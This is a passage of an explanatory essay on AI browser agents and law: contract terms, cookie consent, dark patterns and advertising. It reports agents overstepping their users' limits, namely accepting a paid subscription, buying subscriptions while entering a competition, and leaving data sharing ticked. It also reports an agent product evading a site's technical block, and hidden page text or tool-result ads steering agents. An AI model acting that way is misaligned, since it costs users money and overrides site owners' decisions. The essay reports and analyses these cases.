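But she only asked about bags. If a human assistant had done this, she could argue that he had exceeded his authority, and the magazine would need to show that something she did made him look authorised. The tool view helps users get their agents into sites, but it works against her here. If a person is responsible for what her tools do, it is hard to argue that a tool exceeded its authority. E-SIGN's attribution condition leaves room for a different answer, and there is little precedent either way. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit as finding "little to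 no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

It seems fairer not to hold her to the subscription, unless she made it likely by, say, telling the agent to get the guide whatever it took. If she later notices it and keeps reading the magazine, she'll have trouble denying that she accepted the subscription.

Even if she has a contract, the law could treat its two awkward clauses differently. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a federal statute on online subscriptions, requires a seller to disclose the material terms clearly before taking billing details, and to get the consumer's "express informed consent" before charging her. E-SIGN leaves such consumer-protection rules in force. The traveller could argue that she never gave informed consent. The magazine would answer that it showed the renewal terms clearly to whoever was at the screen and couldn't know that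 this was software. That answer is weaker if the magazine knew it was dealing with software.

E-SIGN also has a consent rule for information that the law requires a business to give a consumer in writing. The business can provide it electronically instead only if the consumer has consented in a way that reasonably demonstrates she can open the electronic record. If an agent ticks the consent box, that demonstrates only that the agent can open it. But the business's failure to get that demonstration from the consumer doesn't by itself void the contract.

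No comparable federal statute requires informed consent to arbitration, so the arbitration clause might well be enforceable, and she would have to dispute her £4 a month before an arbitrator.

### Does an agent's reading count as notice?

Courts ask whether a link to a site's terms was conspicuous because people notice only what catches the eye. That reasoning is weaker for an agent, which can read forty pages of terms in seconds. Software that reads a page's HTML can read pale grey text at the foot as easily as a red button. A site could therefore argue, citing *Register.com*, that the agent knew the terms and that the user did too, since the law generally treats people as knowing what their agents learn while acting for them. If courts agreed, browsewraps that don't bind ordinary visitors would bind visitors who use agents.

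This would be a bad rule. Agents often don't open the terms even when they could, and one that works from screenshots, as Comet's does, may never see the bottom of the page. Sites would also have a reason to put harsh terms where only software would find them. A better rule would require sites to present terms as clearly as a human visitor needs, and would treat the user as knowing a term only if her agent showed it to her or she had told the agent to decide such things for her. Without that last condition, a user could escape every contract by telling her agent to accept all terms without showing them to her.

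Agents may also leave better evidence than people do. It's hard to test a person's claim that she never saw a clause, but an operator's logs might show that her agent opened the clause and summarised it wrongly. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), who advise retailers, recommend in *Who's Really at the Keyboard* that shops keep old versions of their pages to distinguish what they displayed from what an AI tool may have summarised.

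### Clauses that restrict agents

Pattison and colleagues cite terms from Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn and the *New York Times* that restrict agents by banning bots, forbidding customers to share their credentials, or prohibiting the use of content for "machine learning or AI".

These clauses would affect the traveller's agent differently. A ban on bots or automated access covers it from the first click, if a court reads "bot" to include an agent working for one customer. A ban on sharing credentials covers a cloud agent that has her password, but arguably not one that runs in her own browser and never receives it. A ban on machine learning seems to be aimed at training. An agent that reads one article to answer one question isn't training a model, though the words "or AI" might be broad enough to cover it.

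Amazon's terms prohibit automated tools such as robots and data mining, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that its Conditions of Use also require AI agents to identify themselves in its store, and it demanded that Perplexity respect its decisions about them. An agent that identifies itself can therefore still be refused, and doing so may only make it easier to refuse. Amazon says in its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it told Perplexity that agents must act transparently and that Comet's agent wasn't allowed in the store.

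Nikita Bier, X's head of product, threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent that can control a browser already logged in as the user. Pattison and colleagues count this threat, like the written clauses, as a deterrent. For someone who depends on an account, the threat may be a stronger deterrent than the terms.

A site could also write a narrower clause that lets agents search and fill a basket but requires a person to confirm the order. That would ease much of a shop's worry about mistaken orders and still save users most of the tedious work. The shop would still have trouble telling whether a person or an agent had confirmed the order.

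### What the Ninth Circuit left to contract

In a footnote to the August ruling, the judges wrote that the outcome didn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) interprets this to mean that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act isn't the way to enforce such terms on these facts. The judges didn't decide whether Amazon's terms are enforceable or whether anyone had broken them. Amazon would have to prove both in a contract claim.

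The footnote refers to terms for Amazon's users, and a contract binds only its parties. Amazon's customers are parties to its terms, but Perplexity and Meta may not be. Constantin reported that when Amazon blocked Muse in September, customers saw a popup that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The popup also said that customers had agreed to those conditions, which implies that the shopper is the one in breach. To use the terms against the agent's operator, Amazon would have to show that the operator had accepted them itself, perhaps by opening test accounts, or that it had induced customers to break them, which can be a tort.

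Amazon would gain little from suing a shopper for using an agent. It would have to prove which version of the terms she accepted and that an agent made the visit, which is difficult when the agent's requests look like Chrome's. To recover more than a token sum, it would also have to prove a loss, and a customer who buys through an agent still pays for the goods. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages, but it would struggle to put a figure on that for one customer. Closing her account is cheaper and doesn't require going to court. She could lose her order history and any stored credit because of a clause she never noticed.

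Terms are more useful to a site that also uses technical blocks. Amazon alleges that it put up a barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded it, according to PPC Land. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to document this kind of circumvention, prohibit agents explicitly, and make their consent mechanisms conspicuous.

Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries that if more sites follow that advice, people could accidentally incur serious liability unless they check that they have permission to visit every service they use. But he also thinks site owners need some legal power to fend off hostile attacks, and he expects them to claim more power than they should have.

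### How an agent should treat the terms

An agent should read the terms before doing anything that could commit its user, such as opening an account, starting a trial or paying. Reading them for a quick look at a public page would be excessive. If the agent learns along the way that the site doesn't want agents, it should take that preference seriously, even if no contract exists.

The agent should keep its summary short, because a user who skips forty pages of terms will also skip a four-page summary. The traveller needs to know that the magazine will charge her £4 a month after the seven-day trial until she cancels, and that by signing up she gives up her right to go to court. The agent should link to both clauses, quote any wording it is unsure about, and wait for her answer.

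The user should decide whenever a term costs money, renews, gives up a legal right or puts an existing account at risk. She can decide in advance with an instruction such as "Never accept a trial that renews", which saves her from answering the same question every week. But the agent shouldn't assume she accepts a subscription just because she wants to know about cabin bags.

If the terms of her account forbid agents, the agent should stop using the account and tell her why. It can still prepare an order for her to place herself, use an interface the site provides for software, or try another shop. If the terms only require identification, it should identify itself or tell her that it can't. It shouldn't pose as a person or try to get around a block. The clause may be unenforceable, but she could lose the account, and she hasn't agreed to take that risk.

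Many people will find this too deferential. Hardly anyone reads standard terms and nobody negotiates them, so a company can use them to forbid whatever threatens its business. Pattison and colleagues describe terms of service as private regulation and doubt that protecting a competitive position is a legitimate reason to restrict agents. They have a point, since Amazon's customers accepted its conditions in order to buy things, and few can have had a view on AI agents at the time.

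That is a good reason for users to contest such clauses and for courts and legislatures to limit them, but a weaker reason for an agent to break one without asking. Some clauses protect other customers, such as a limit on how many concert tickets one buyer may take, and an agent in the middle of a task is poorly placed to judge which clauses should be followed.

Agents also weaken the best excuse for ignoring boilerplate, which is lack of time to read it. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could compare terms for their users and help them complain or leave as a group. If a thousand agents report that one magazine's trial renews for a year and its rival's doesn't, the first magazine may start losing subscribers over a clause that nobody used to read.

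## Consent banners when software does the clicking

An agent that clicks "accept all" on a cookie banner does its user no visible harm, whereas one that ticks "I agree" at a checkout can cost her money. She will probably never hear about the cookies, but if the agent works in her own browser, they may stay there after the task is over, and advertisers can use them to recognise her when she browses herself. The law is also stricter about consent to tracking than about contracts. Terms can bind a person who never read them, but her consent to tracking is valid only if the site has told her what it involves.

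### Why sites ask

Websites show consent banners because of two EU laws. One, the ePrivacy Directive, forbids a site to store information on a visitor's device, or to read what is already there, unless she has consented or the service she asked for strictly needs it. A site therefore needs her consent for a cookie that lets an advertising company follow her from site to site, but not for one that stores the contents of her shopping basket.

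The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence doesn't count, and in *Planet49* (2019) the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't either. The site must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

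Refusing has no such conditions. In the EU, a visitor who ignores the banner has refused. In California, a business can generally sell or share a visitor's data until she objects. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a study of tracking in several countries, used a crawler that left every banner untouched. This amounted to a refusal in Germany and Spain, but in California it left the visitor opted in. An agent that ignores banners therefore protects a user in Germany better than a user in California.

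### Whether an agent's click is consent

The traveller's search for flights could happen in three ways, all under EU law. In the first, she has told her agent beforehand how to answer consent banners. In the second, she has said nothing about them and the agent picks a button anyway. In the third, she has also said nothing, and the agent clicks "accept all" only to reach the fares behind the banner.

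Consent is freely given if the user has a real choice and can refuse without losing out. A standing instruction meets this condition well, arguably better than an ordinary click, because she gives it at leisure and not while a banner blocks the page. If she gave no instruction, she made no choice, however fair the banner was. The agent's click on "accept" to reach the fares has the same defect. It has a second one if the site offered no way to refuse, because even her own click would then be doubtful consent. If there was a "reject" button, the site offered a choice and the agent failed to use it.

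Consent is specific only if it is given for particular purposes. An instruction to "accept everything, everywhere" fails because it names no purpose. "Let sites count their visitors, but refuse advertising cookies" comes much closer. A user who asks her agent only to find cheap flights hasn't specified any purpose she consents to. If the agent clicks "accept all" to clear the page, it accepts every purpose on the banner, though she has considered none of them.

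The requirement that consent be informed is the hardest for a standing instruction to meet. The user has to know at least who wants her data and why, but she gave the instruction before she had heard of this site or its partners. The agent could read the whole list of partners and compare it with her instruction, but she still wouldn't have the information herself. Contract law sometimes treats a person as knowing what her agent knows, but it's doubtful that this applies to a rule meant to protect her own understanding. In the other two cases she doesn't even know that the site asked.

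An agent's click on a consent banner may not express the user's wishes, even if it looks unambiguous to the server. If the user has given the agent a standing instruction, the click can express her choice. If the agent clicks only to reach the page, it doesn't. The site receives the same signal in both cases, which is a problem for a company that has to prove consent.

An instruction to refuse works without difficulty, because refusal doesn't have to meet the four conditions. A narrow instruction to accept might be valid, although the information problem remains. The other two clicks almost certainly aren't consent. That may be little comfort to her. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that tracking systems often treat the signal as permission even when the consent is legally invalid.

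### What regulators have said

European regulators have started to write about agents, but they don't seem to have settled this question. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, does not appear to have published a position on agents that give consent.

In early views published in January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that explicit consent may be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as being able to use the system without handing over the data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The warning concerned sensitive categories such as health data, not cookies. The ICO is more hopeful that agents could help people with privacy settings. Its *Innovation opportunities* says that dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't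 otherwise make, often lead to settings people didn't want, and that the ICO is keen to explore agents that take on some of the burden.

Spain's authority, the AEPD, followed in February with guidance that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described as the first this detailed from a European data-protection authority. Under the guidance, an agent is a technical means and whoever deploys it remains responsible, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Responsibility is therefore clear when a company runs an agent on its customers' data, but less clear for the traveller, whose agent is the operator's product but runs on her instructions.

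### What agents do at banners

Saito and colleagues ran the largest test of cookie banners, with 24,120 trials. They built mock websites, including a shop and a weather page, that each opened with a banner blocking the content. They varied the banner's design in nine ways and used an open-source tool, Browser Use, to run agents built on six models. Some agents received only the task. Others were also told "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy", and a third group got the task framed as an emergency.

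Agents with no privacy instruction accepted the cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they made an explicit choice. The instruction to refuse cut this to 14.4%, but the models differed greatly in how well they followed it:

| Model | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
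| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.9% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.3% | 3.2% |

The design of the banner mattered at least as much. Uninstructed agents accepted 92% of plain banners, but only 61.8% when the "decline" button was highlighted and 24.6% with a design called the "consequence banner". They accepted every banner that had no decline button. Agents told to refuse accepted 46.7% of those banners, compared with 5.2% of plain ones. *SusBench* (2025) cites an experiment in which removing the opt-out button also raised consent among people, by more than 20 percentage points.

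Commercial products behaved less uniformly. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) asked eight of them to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. One shoe's page had a cookie banner that made it equally easy to accept or deny all cookies. In one version the agent could ignore the banner, in another the banner covered the page, and in the third the price appeared only after the agent had accepted or denied cookies.

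Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies at least once. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use rejected cookies when it could have ignored the banner, closed the banner that covered the page, and accepted cookies when the banner required a choice. ChatGPT agent also accepted when the banner required a choice, although it could have found the price in the page's source code. Browser Use running on Chromium accepted every time because it came with an extension that removes banners by accepting cookies. Claude for Chrome never accepted, and Google's Project Mariner told the user about the banner. Perplexity's Comet blocked the banner before it loaded, which leaves a European user untracked but doesn't register an objection for a Californian.

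These unintended effects of engineering can last beyond a single task, because four of the products kept some browsing data, such as cookies, from one task to the next. One of them, Director, neither told users about this nor let them delete the data.

In a smaller experiment, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ten times each on three banners. Claude and Gemini always accepted a harmless footer banner and a banner that blocked the page. GPT-4o ignored the footer and accepted the blocking banner eight times. None of the models accepted a "predatory" banner full of sensational and contradictory claims, whereas manipulative language raised acceptance to 98.6% in the tests by Saito and colleagues. Perhaps the cruder banner looked like a scam. None of the models opened the detailed settings on any banner, so a user who wanted to allow only some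 cookies would have got all or nothing.

### Manipulation beyond cookies

Cookie banners are a mild example of the manipulative designs that agents meet. For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns they could switch on or off. One was a cookie pop-up with a bright "accept" button and a refusal hidden several clicks away. Another slipped a warranty into the shopping basket. When a single dark pattern was present, the six agents tested fell for it 41% of the time on average.

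Individual agents ranged widely around that average, from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Agents that were better at finishing tasks were also easier to manipulate. The weaker agents were no better at spotting the tricks, but many got stuck on a pop-up or failed before they reached the checkout, where they would have fallen for the warranty.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared agents with people on 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Dark patterns successfully manipulated agents in 55% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31% to 33% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, agents almost always finished the task and never took the unwanted action, so the design clearly caused the failures. The researchers also report that larger models, and models that reason for longer, were more susceptible. The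 main results don't fully fit that pattern, since GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o, though it still fell for about 70% of the dark patterns.

All these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models may behave better, but that isn't a safe assumption, because the weakness doesn't seem to be a lack of intelligence. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning that agents produced as they worked. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Unticking it wasn't part of their task, and both left it ticked. One wrote that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one".

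Tang and colleagues also tested whether a person watching the agent would help. Their 22 participants did half of 16 tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the rest. Supervision raised the share who avoided the harmful default from 33% to 80%. Across all the tasks, it helped in ten, made no difference in four and did harm in two. But supervisors looked mainly at whatever the agent was doing and noticed fewer manipulations than when they worked alone. Some of the improvement came from people stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which is sensible but saves them little work.

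Warnings only partly protect agents. In a small test by Ersoy and colleagues, agents given specific instructions for avoiding a trick still fell for it 43% of the time.

### A preference sent by machine

A browser could send the user's preference directly, so that no one has to interpret a banner. Global Privacy Control does this by adding one line to each web request, telling the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. A banner's design, such as the colour of a button, can't affect this preference signal. But like robots.txt, the signal protects the visitor only if the site's operator chooses to honour it or the law requires it.

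California already requires sites to honour opt-out signals, but until it passed a new act in October 2025, it didn't require browser makers to offer them, according to BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566)* (2025). Under the act, every desktop and mobile browser must include the signal from January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026), so the requirement is not yet in force as of December 2026. The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", as quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Browser makers aren't liable if a site ignores the signal, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*.

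The act should cover a browser such as Comet, which people use as their ordinary browser. It's less clear whether it covers a browser in an operator's data centre that only an agent controls. Even on the user's own computer, a choice made in their usual profile might not reach the sites the agent visits, because Ukani and colleagues found that Browser Use opens Chrome with a separate profile. Operators should copy the user's setting to that profile.

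The EU nearly did the same. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Its Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR, and Article 88b would have required sites to respect machine-readable consent signals from browsers. The Council, which represents national governments, dropped Article 88b in June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes intense lobbying before the decision.

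In September, nineteen civil-society groups, businesses and academics asked the EU to restore the cookie banner fix, in noyb's *Open Letter*. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reported that they see it as the only real simplification in the package. They want signals that are binding for each company and each purpose, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). That would fit the GDPR's requirement for specific consent better than a single switch does.

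The Council's negotiating position of October 21 still deletes both articles, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). It exempts six purposes from consent, including audience counts and the measurement of advertisements matched only to the page, and makes a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026), and could still restore the signal in negotiations. For now, agents in Europe have to deal with the banners.

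### Refuse, remember or ask

An agent could ask its user at every banner. This comes closest to the kind of consent the GDPR describes, provided the agent tells her who wants the data and why. But during a search for flights across a dozen sites, the agent would interrupt her at each one, and she would soon approve whatever it showed her. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues often accepted unnecessary registration because they were used to it.

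A stored preference avoids the interruptions and lets her allow some purposes but not others, but it is hard to carry out. *A Large-Scale Study of Cookie Banner Interaction Tools* compared browser extensions that answer banners automatically and found that they left different cookies even when set to the same choice. All of them increased tracking requests except when set to reject everything. She also has to be able to change her mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when agents pass work to other agents, a user's withdrawal of consent may not reach all of them.

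When a user has given no instructions, the agent's best default is to refuse everything optional. In Europe this matches the legal default, and a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken acceptance. The user can later tell the agent to accept a kind of cookie she doesn't mind. If a site won't show its page without tracking, the agent should look elsewhere or ask her. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which the agent handles routine banners, refers unclear or risky ones to the user and keeps its reasoning for her to review. Freiberger's agent also warns her if a site is a problem even with minimal consent, and suggests another one.

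Operators shouldn't rely on the model to refuse cookies, since agents told to deny them all still accepted them one time in seven. Ordinary code in the browser can block optional cookies, send the opt-out signal and delete any cookies that still get through. The model then handles only the pages where that fails.

### What publishers would lose

Publishers object that automatic refusal reduces their income. Advertisers generally pay more for readers they can identify, and some of that money funds articles that anyone can read free. A person who sees a magazine's banner might accept because she likes the magazine. If she once set a switch to refuse, or her agent refuses by default, the magazine has no chance to persuade her. Automatic refusal also gives the few companies that make browsers and agents considerable power over other companies' revenue.

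Publishers could lose income, but the law never guaranteed that visitors would consent. Protecting income that depends on tired visitors is a poor reason to keep the "reject" button hard to find. Publishers can still charge readers or sell advertisements matched to the page, which the Council's text would let them measure without consent. A signal that works site by site would let the traveller make an exception for a magazine she wants to support. An agent's "accept all" is also worth less than it seems, because the resulting profile records what software clicked on.

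Publishers have a better complaint about refusals that outlast the agent's visit. Suppose the agent works in the traveller's own browser and refuses the magazine's cookies while looking up bag fees. Under the Council's text, the magazine might then have to wait four months before asking her, although she never saw the question and might have said yes. The magazine would have no grievance if she had chosen to refuse. But an agent that refuses by default should limit the refusal to its own session, so that she can answer the banner when she visits.

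## Advertising that no person sees

Advertisers pay less to reach a reader who has refused cookies. When an AI agent visits a page, they may pay for an ad even if no person sees it.

### How a page view becomes money

When the traveller opens the magazine's free guide to Lisbon, a script in her browser requests an ad from an advertising company to show beside the text. Advertisers bid for the space in a fraction of a second, and the winner's ad loads, which counts as an impression. If she clicks on the ad, that counts as a click, and if she goes on to book a room, that counts as a conversion. Advertisers can pay for any of these. Companies that want people to remember their name mostly pay per thousand impressions, shops often pay per click, and some sites earn a commission on sales that start from their links.

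By the usual industry standard, a display advertisement counts as viewable if at least half of it is on the screen for one second, even if nobody is looking. Advertising companies therefore try to filter out "invalid traffic", meaning views and clicks that advertisers shouldn't pay for. The Media Rating Council, an American body that audits audience measurement, calls this traffic "general" if companies can remove it with routine checks, such as a list of known crawlers and data-centre addresses. It calls the traffic "sophisticated" if finding it takes more analysis, as with bots that fraudsters build to imitate people.

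A browser agent searching for a hotel looks like a person, as a fraudster's bot does, but its user really wants one and nobody is trying to cheat the advertiser. The advertiser still hasn't reached anyone. User-triggered fetches cause less trouble because they mostly don't load the advertisement, so the advertiser doesn't pay for it.

### When agents make a fifth of the visits

Suppose the guide gets 100,000 visits a month, 20,000 of them from browser agents. This 20% share is far above the 0.2% of visitors that Packer counted, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Each visit shows one advertisement for a Lisbon hotel, which pays £5 per thousand impressions. One person in 200 clicks on it, and agents never do. The example ignores the advertising company's cut.

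| | The hotel pays for agents' views | A filter removes agents' views |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions on the bill | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Magazine's income | £500 | £400 |
| Hotel's cost per thousand people | £6.25 | £5.00 |
| Clicks per thousand impressions on the bill | 4 | 5 |

Without a filter, the hotel wastes £100 on software. With one, the magazine gets £100 less and still has to serve the 20,000 visits.

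How much the magazine has lost to agents depends on whether their users would otherwise have read the guide themselves. If all of them would have, its earnings have fallen from £500 to £400. If none of them would have, it was already earning £400 and has lost only the cost of serving pages to the agents.

Charging for agents' views probably wouldn't help the magazine for long. The hotel would notice it was getting four clicks per thousand impressions instead of five, and would have reason to cut its bid by a fifth, to £4. The magazine's revenue would then fall back to £400. If the hotel couldn't tell which sites agents visit, it might cut its bids everywhere, and magazines with no agent traffic would earn less too. Honest publishers therefore benefit from filtering out agents' views accurately, even though they earn less at first.

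Accurate filtering is hard, though. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two neural networks that sort visitors into people and bots mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of agents for people. Simpler detectors caught the agents, but only by relying on coincidental features. At the higher error rate, the hotel would still pay for 7,820 agent views, or about £39 of the £100. The advertising industry's filters may be more or less accurate.

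In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon argued that AI-generated traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent impressions before charging advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so even a small counting error could matter.

The complaint is plausible, but much of the difficulty arises because Comet's requests look like Chrome's. If the agent identified itself, Amazon could fairly easily exclude its ad views from advertisers' bills. This is a better argument for making agents identify themselves than for banning them. Amazon is also less exposed than the magazine, because it still makes a sale if an agent ignores every sponsored suitcase and buys another one, though it loses the chance to charge a seller for influencing the choice. eMarketer suggests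 that smaller shops may welcome agents that buy things, even if these agents also encourage shops to keep undercutting one another on price.

### What agents do with advertisements

For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl built a copy of the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian newspaper, and filled it with banners, animations, carousels and videos. They gave agents ten tasks, such as subscribing, looking for discount codes and summarising the sports news. The three models from the cookie-banner tests, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, did each task ten times through Browser Use, which works mainly from a page's HTML. The researchers also tried OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots.

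The agents often clicked some advertisements but ignored others. In 120 Browser Use runs on tasks that involved subscribing, they clicked an "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen 79 times and the "Subscribe" link in the page header 40 times. In the remaining run, Gemini typed the address. No agent clicked the side banners, which led to the same place.

The researchers then removed the strip and changed how they built the side banners. No agent clicked a button drawn into the picture. Agents clicked in 19 of 30 runs when a real HTML button was laid over the picture, and adding off-screen text to the page's code got clicks in 29 of 30. Operator used the header link whichever kind of button the banner had. The hidden text is useful to advertisers but worrying for users, because they can't see what has persuaded their agent.

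The agents also stopped looking early. When the researchers put a discount code ten screens down, the Browser Use agents scrolled between 0.7 and 2.5 times on average and never found it. When a video showed a code for two seconds, the agents found it in only one run, in which GPT-4o happened to stay on the page long enough. Claude always found a code on the third slide of a carousel, but only because it was slow enough to still be on the page when the slide appeared.

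One promotion with more serious effects offered 20% off subscriptions and a chance to win a trip to Jesolo, an Italian beach resort. The researchers told the agents to find any competitions and sign up. GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. The researchers had supplied made-up card details, which the agents may have taken as permission to spend. Still, a person who asks an agent to enter a competition would probably want to know that entering costs money.

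These results come from one site and from models that are now old. Most of the advertisements the agents clicked offered what the task required. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which formats agents notice, but weak evidence of how often they click banners irrelevant to their task.

*SusBench* has some evidence on accidental clicks. Agents that worked only from screenshots avoided advertisements disguised as working buttons more often than Browser Use running Gemini or Claude, with a difference of almost 40% in avoidance rate. Browser Use draws a box around each thing the model can click, and the box sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" beside the fake button. With pop-up advertisements, Browser Use had marked the tiny close button for its models, and they did much better than the screenshot agents or people. Whether an agent clicks by mistake therefore depends partly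 on how its software presents the page, which the operator can change.

Some advertisements now reach AI models through tools rather than web pages. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined servers that offer tools to models through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some of these servers put advertisements in the results they return, where the model reads them and the user may not. The study confirmed 101,363 server addresses and measured the advertisements in their results. It also cites earlier experiments in which commercial text in a model's input changed the products the model chose. An advertiser might therefore pay for an advertisement that no person sees, but a traveller who asked for the cheapest flight would have reason to object if it led the model to choose a more expensive one.

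### Visitors who no longer arrive

Publishers worry more about people not visiting their sites at all than about miscounted impressions. They often cite Cloudflare's crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of HTML pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends to a site. Google's ratio is about five. Chowdhury collects much higher figures for AI companies. Anthropic's ratio was 286,000 in January 2025 and 38,000 that July, when OpenAI's was near 1,100 and Perplexity's was 194. By July 2026 Anthropic's had fallen below 2,000, OpenAI's was in the high hundreds, and Perplexity's had hardly changed.

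The ratios are rough and vary a lot with the dates chosen. Visits from phone apps often arrive without the header that shows where the visitor came from, so the true ratios may be lower. Anthropic's ratio fell in 2026 as the company split its traffic among clients with separate purposes, and some of the drop may just reflect the new labels. Cloudflare also sells the tools that publishers use to block or charge crawlers.

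The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits with one. They ended their session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused these differences, and the searches that produce summaries may well differ from those that don't. Pew also had to rerun the searches to work out who had seen a summary.

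Neither measurement isolates agents that act for a user. Crawlers account for most of the fetching in Cloudflare's ratio, and crawlers that gather training data don't send visitors back to the sites they fetch from. Pew studied people reading Google's summaries, not people sending software to other sites. The figures explain why publishers distrust AI companies, but the magazine can't use them to work out how many readers it loses to agents like the traveller's.

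### Cloudflare's rule for pages with advertisements

Many publishers leave the decision about agents to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. In July 2026 it gave all its customers separate controls for three kinds of AI traffic (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). "Search" and "Training" cover the two kinds of crawler, and "Agent" covers user-triggered fetches and browser agents. A site can allow each kind, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements.

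Cloudflare also announced that from September 15 it would block Training and Agent traffic on pages with advertisements for every new domain, unless the owner chose otherwise. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner meant a person to see the page, and wrote that on such pages "we treat human attention as the end goal". Search traffic would still be allowed because it sends visitors back.

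That default never took effect in its original form. In August, Lee wrote in *Say it once* that new customers would start with no blocks unless they ticked "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain". Ticking it would set Training to "Disallow", which asks crawlers not to train on the site but lets cooperating search engines keep indexing it. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the version that took effect on September 15, which mostly concerned those search engines.

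The rule for agents remained in place for some sites, according to *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a guide from Blaze Commerce, a company that helps online shops. New sites that rely on advertising block agents on pages with ads, as do existing sites that had switched on the older "Block AI bots" setting. New sites without ads allow agents. If that is right, some owners who objected to training crawlers now also block agents with a user waiting, perhaps without noticing. Lee's August post mentions only the change to Training, so an owner who read it might not expect this.

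Cloudflare's reasoning suits the magazine's guide quite well. It suits a shop or an airline less well, because their pages may carry banner ads but exist mainly to sell things, which an agent can buy. Blocking the traveller's agent also earns the magazine nothing unless she then visits the site herself, and the agent may read another guide instead.

### Does a visitor owe attention?

The default rests on an older idea that readers get a page free in exchange for looking at its advertisements. The guide is free because advertisers pay to reach its readers. The traveller knows this and reads it anyway, so she has accepted the bargain. If she sends an agent, she gets the guide without looking at the advertisements in return.

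Advertising does fund the magazine and many other sites, but the claim that readers agree to look at the advertisements in return is much weaker. People have always turned past newspaper advertisements and left the room during commercials, and hardly anyone thinks they cheated. The hotel's price already allows for this. It pays half a penny per impression because 199 people in 200 won't click. It is buying a chance that someone will notice, which the magazine can sell without any reader promising to look.

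In a more careful version of this argument, the visitor owes the site only the chance to show her an advertisement. She may ignore the advertisement, but she shouldn't remove it. Ad blockers are a test case for this version because they remove advertisements.

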